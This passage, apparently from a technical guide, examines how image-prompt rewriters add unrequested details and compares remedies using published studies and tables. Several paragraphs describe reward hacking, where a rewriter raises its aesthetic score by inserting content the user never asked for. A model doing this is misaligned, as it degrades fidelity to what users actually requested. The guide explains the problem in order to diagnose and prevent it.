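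Some of the rewrites have problems that the numbers don't measure. The rewriter added "intricate, elegant" and "digital painting" to "The roof is wet from the rain", which doesn't help someone who wanted a photograph. It also added an artist's name to a prompt for a rabbit in a space suit. The researchers noticed that long rewrites of very short inputs were sometimes attractive but misleading, and varied the maximum length during training to discourage them.

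The same thing could happen to the birthday cake. If pictures with a smiling girl get higher aesthetic scores, a rewriter trained this way will learn to add girls, and the CLIP score may hardly change because the cake and candles are still there. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on training generators, reports a related gap in existing reward models, which did not fully capture how much a reward aimed at visual artifacts improved the plausibility of images.

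Tencent's *PromptEnhancer* is a more recent rewriter with a more detailed reward. It writes eight versions of each training prompt, a generator draws them all, and a scoring model trained to assess 24 points, such as counting and the position of text, rates each picture. On Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1 generator, rewriting raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on average and by 15.0 for counting. Accuracy fell by less than a point in each of two categories, and the paper suggests that rewriting may sometimes make simple requests ambiguous or too specific.

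This improves on Promptist, but none of the 24 points covers things nobody asked for. The negation point applies only when a user has forbidden something, such as scallions in noodles. Unless the user wrote "no people", the rewriter isn't penalized for adding the girl beside the cake. The training data gives some protection, because Tencent used another model to discard example rewrites that changed the meaning or lost information. Annotators then chose the version that best matched the request and looked best.

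Newer rewards still include appearance. *PRISM* (2026) describes a rewriter whose reward combines meaning, aesthetics and general preference. An operator choosing a trained rewriter should ask what its reward measured, especially whether adding an unrequested object could lower the score.

### Tightening the instructions

The easiest fix is to edit the rewriter's instructions. For the cake, a suitable rule might be: "Add only details that any picture of this request must show. Do not add people, animals or separate objects." The rule should go in the rewriter's instructions rather than the revised prompt, because a generator may draw something that its prompt forbids.

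Before adding rules, the operator should check the existing ones for conflicts. The instructions that Tencent used to produce training examples for *PromptEnhancer* tell the model to assume a photographic style when the request names none, but two rules later tell it not to assume a photo unless the request specifies one. A model can't follow both, and an auditor who found photographs appearing inconsistently could easily blame chance.

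Adding a rule for every complaint makes the instructions longer, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* warns that very long instructions make a model lose focus on the ones that matter for a particular request. A strict rule against adding objects can also make pictures plainer, since the rewriter has less to compose with. If the test with a bare request traced the additions to the language model itself, rewording the instructions may not be enough.

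### Rewriting less often, and from the user's words

Sending detailed requests to the image generator unchanged keeps the rewriter from damaging them. The best argument for doing this is Peinl's experiment, where most of the damage was to long prompts. Skipping the rewrite also saves time and money.

Length is only a rough guide to which prompts need help. "A birthday cake with candles, nothing else in the picture" has ten words and leaves little room for additions, while a 60-word request for a street festival may leave nearly everyone's appearance open. A better rule is to have a language model identify the details that the picture must show but the request doesn't specify, and to let the rewriter fill in only those. This adds a model call, and the model will sometimes misjudge what a request leaves open.

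Rewriting from the user's own messages at every turn keeps additions from building up over a conversation, but it makes the pictures less consistent.

A compromise is to store two lists, one of details the user requested and one of details the rewriter added. At each turn the rewriter may repeat its earlier additions to keep the scene stable, but it may not elaborate on them or add new ones. The scene would then still have only one girl, and removing her at the user's request would mean deleting a single entry. There seem to be no published tests of this method, so an operator who tries it should compare it with both simpler methods.

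### Adding a second rewriter: OpenAI's choice in 2023

Developers can also pass the revised prompt through another model. OpenAI tested this for DALL·E 3 and published scores for all six combinations.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Revised | 64.0 (launched) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

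Adding a second rewriter gained between 10.3 and 13.1 points, while better instructions gained between 3.2 and 6.0. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4, a newer model, and gave the best result when combined with the revised instructions. Even so, OpenAI launched without a second rewriter, partly because of latency and user experience. A second model makes every user wait longer because it has to finish before the generator can start.

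That decision was reasonable on the published figures, but an operator also needs to know how faithful the rewrites are to the user's request. The score measures only compliance with OpenAI's own guidelines, which aimed at more varied descriptions of people. A rewrite could describe everyone's gender and ethnicity as the guidelines required, move the party from the user's kitchen to a garden, and still get full marks. The version that scored 77.1 may have been either more or less faithful than the one that scored 64.0.

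Anyone making the same choice today should measure compliance, unwanted additions and delay separately for each setup. A system could also run the second pass only when needed, for example when the first rewrite adds a person. If that happens in 15% of requests and the second pass takes two seconds, it adds an average delay of 0.3 seconds. The second model could instead compare the revised prompt with the request and delete whatever fails the four questions on the scoring sheet.

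### Rewarding fidelity

An operator who can train the rewriter can change its reward. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that checklists written for each prompt work better as a reward for faithfulness, while scores trained on human comparisons work better for aesthetics. Combining the two rewards improved both qualities and reduced the trade-off between them, so correcting a rewriter doesn't have to make the pictures less attractive.

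A checklist that asks only whether the cake and candles are present still ignores the girl. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore adds questions about what should be absent. These cover explicit prohibitions and also limits that the request implies. If someone asks for a minimalist image, for example, unrequested objects can lower the score even though the user never ruled them out. The paper applies this to training a generator, but the same reward could train a rewriter:

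reward = appearance + share of requested details shown − λ × number of unwanted additions

The weight λ has to be large enough that the penalty for an unwanted addition exceeds the gain in appearance score. If adding a girl raises the appearance score by 0.5 and λ is 0.3, the rewriter still gains by including her. If λ is very large and the judge counts every small detail as unwanted, the rewriter will learn to return the prompt unchanged and lose the benefit of rewriting. The judge should therefore count only changes that the scoring sheet marks as unwanted.

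### Checking a draft image against the request

Some faults don't show until a generator has drawn the prompt. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *VisualPrompter*, built a system that draws first and rewrites afterwards:

1. The generator makes a draft from the user's own prompt.
2. A language model breaks the prompt into small facts. "An old man riding a unicycle" becomes a man, his age, a unicycle and the act of riding.
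3. A vision-language model checks whether each fact is visible in the draft.
4. A language model adds detail only to the missing facts and leaves the others as they were.
5. Another step adds a few style words.

The researchers compared it with three rewriters trained on examples and rewards, using four generators and two benchmarks. The score is the percentage of questions about requested content that got a "yes".

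| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| As the user wrote it | 78.4 |
| Rewritten by NeuroPrompts | 74.6 |
| Rewritten by Promptist | 76.2 |
| Rewritten by BeautifulPrompt | 53.5 |
| Rewritten by VisualPrompter | 83.0 |

All three trained rewriters did worse on average than no rewriting. Promptist lowered scores even for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the generators Hao and colleagues had used, so a mismatch between rewriter and generator doesn't fully explain the result. But NeuroPrompts raised both scores for another generator, Janus-Pro, so training on rewards doesn't always reduce fidelity.

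VisualPrompter's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Qwen2-VL models both checked the drafts and judged the final pictures. The score also covers only what users asked for, so it doesn't penalize additions. In the published example, the finished prompt for the old man on the unicycle includes "outdoors" and "elegant", which the user never mentioned. An operator worried about additions could leave out the last step.

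Drawing a draft for every request takes extra time and compute, so Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, moved that work into training. Their system, FaithRewriter, draws an image from an ordinary rewrite. If the image clearly violates the request, a model that can read images identifies the words responsible and writes a corrected prompt. The generator then draws the corrected prompt, and a judge keeps the pair only if the correction fixes the fault, preserves the user's intent and introduces no new faults.

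A small language model then learns to prefer the corrected version over the faulty one. Both versions are long and fluent, so the model can't succeed just by writing more. In use, it needs only text and makes no drafts. Training requires generating many candidates, however, because only 35% to 45% passed the checks. Producing 10,000 pairs took roughly 22,000 to 28,000 candidates.

The table compares FaithRewriter with *PromptEnhancer*, both based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. It gives the percentage of questions about each picture that were answered correctly, as judged by three models.

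| Judge | Prompts as written | PromptEnhancer | FaithRewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62.1 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 72.7 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 64.4 | 74.4 | 77.9 |

Rewriting helped even though these prompts were already dense and detailed, so a blanket rule against rewriting long prompts would give up such gains. The choice of rewriter matters, though, since an untrained Llama model scored below the original prompts with all three judges. PromptEnhancer beat the original prompts on the questions, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL gave it lower overall ratings for alignment with the text. Unrequested additions could explain those lower ratings, but the ratings don't identify the cause.

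In one study, 62 people ranked pictures by how faithfully they followed the prompt. FaithRewriter's average rank was 1.41, against 2.36 for a rewriter trained only on text and 3.55 for the original prompts. The benchmark favors FaithRewriter somewhat, because Liu and colleagues built it around the six types of fault they trained the system to avoid. On GenEval, which they didn't design, the score rose only from 0.87 to 0.89.

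Asking a rewriter to criticize and improve its own text costs little, but it barely helped in this experiment. It raised the Gemini score from 66.4 to 66.5, while letting a model see the picture raised it to 68.1. Self-criticism evidently misses most faults that appear only in the generated image. It might do better on unwanted additions, which are usually visible in the text, but the experiment didn't test that separately.

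Neither system would reliably remove the girl, because VisualPrompter looks for missing content and FaithRewriter discards training examples whose pictures don't clearly violate the request. FaithRewriter does catch some additions that come from misreading. For a prompt describing an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table", the picture from the ordinary rewrite contained an actual coffee table, and FaithRewriter's did not. To catch the rest, the checking model would also have to list every prominent thing in the draft and determine whether the request states or implies it.

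### Letting the user decide

Operators often can't know whether a user has an exact picture in mind, so it may be better to ask. Google Cloud's web console for Imagen shows the enhanced prompt in a box where the user can edit it before inserting it. The user can then delete an unrequested addition, such as a girl, before the image is generated.

Asking users to approve the rewritten prompt adds a step and a lot of reading. Few people who typed five words will want to check 120, and many will probably approve the text unread. A short list of additions, such as "Added: a girl, balloons, a wooden table", with a button to remove each item, would be easier to use. Approval also can't prevent the generator from making its own additions.

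An off switch for the rewriter suits people like the participants who were copying a target picture. It has to be a real setting, because Jahani and colleagues found that an instruction to leave prompts unchanged works only partly. But generators trained on long captions do poorly with short prompts, so turning the rewriter off is better as an option for experienced users than as the default for everyone.

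### Editing the finished picture

The last option is to leave the prompt alone and correct the image. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this as a way to make images safer. Their model describes what is wrong with a finished image and edits it, repeating if necessary. They compared it with two prompt-modifying methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts likely to produce harmful images. A higher CLIP score means a closer match to what the user wrote.

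| Method | Safe images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 85.3% | 33.57 |
| PromptGuard (changes the prompt) | 96.9% | 25.06 |
| SAFREE (changes the prompt) | 93.8% | 32.34 |
| SafeEditor (changes the picture) | 94.4% | 32.55 |

PromptGuard produced safe images most often, but its images matched the request much less closely. Editing the images preserved nearly all of the match, but so did SAFREE, so the table doesn't show that changing the picture is always better than changing the prompt. In this field, prompt modification can also mean altering the generator's internal representation of the text, so the comparison with a commercial rewriter is indirect.

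An edit such as "remove the girl" is useful when the rewriter has made an ordinary addition and the rest of the picture is right. However, it requires another generation and may change other details. The earlier revised prompt also still mentions the girl, so she may reappear at the next turn.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

A retest should use the audit's original prompts and others that nobody looked at while choosing the remedy, because it is easy to write instructions that fix only the known examples. It should count missing details as well as additions, since a rewriter that stops adding things may also stop describing what the user wanted. Thirty runs before the change and thirty after are enough to detect a fall in how often one addition appears from 80% to 40%, but detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes more than 400 runs each time.

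The pairings below are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. No study has compared all these remedies on one commercial rewriter.

| Fault | Remedy to try first | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Adds people or prominent objects to short requests | Tighten the instructions, and penalize additions in training if that fails | Repeat each prompt 30 times and count unwanted additions |
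| Drops or contradicts details in long requests | Rewrite only what the request leaves open | Compare long prompts with and without rewriting |
| Makes everything look polished or painted | Remove the style rule, or reduce the reward for appearance | Use requests for plain photographs and rate style and fidelity separately |
| Uses the same clichés for one country or group | Allow local detail only where the scene calls for it | Measure how many unrelated scenes contain the most distinctive words |
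| Keeps a detail in the text, but the picture lacks it | Check a draft image, or use a rewriter trained on such checks | Ask questions written in advance, with a judge the system didn't use |
| Adds more at every turn | Rewrite from the user's own messages, or freeze the supplied details | Run the ten-turn series of small edits |
| Adds restricted content to harmless requests | Tighten the instructions and filter both the revised prompt and the image | Run about 3,000 harmless requests if the fault is as rare as one in 1,000 |
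| Prevents users from getting an exact picture | Offer an off switch or show the additions for approval | Ask people to reproduce a target image with and without the change |
| Spoils one part of an otherwise good picture | Edit the picture and remove the addition from the stored prompt | Check the rest of the picture and the next turn's revised prompt |
| Appears to add something that the generator adds by itself | Leave the rewriter alone and edit the picture or change the generator | Repeat the comparison using the original prompt |
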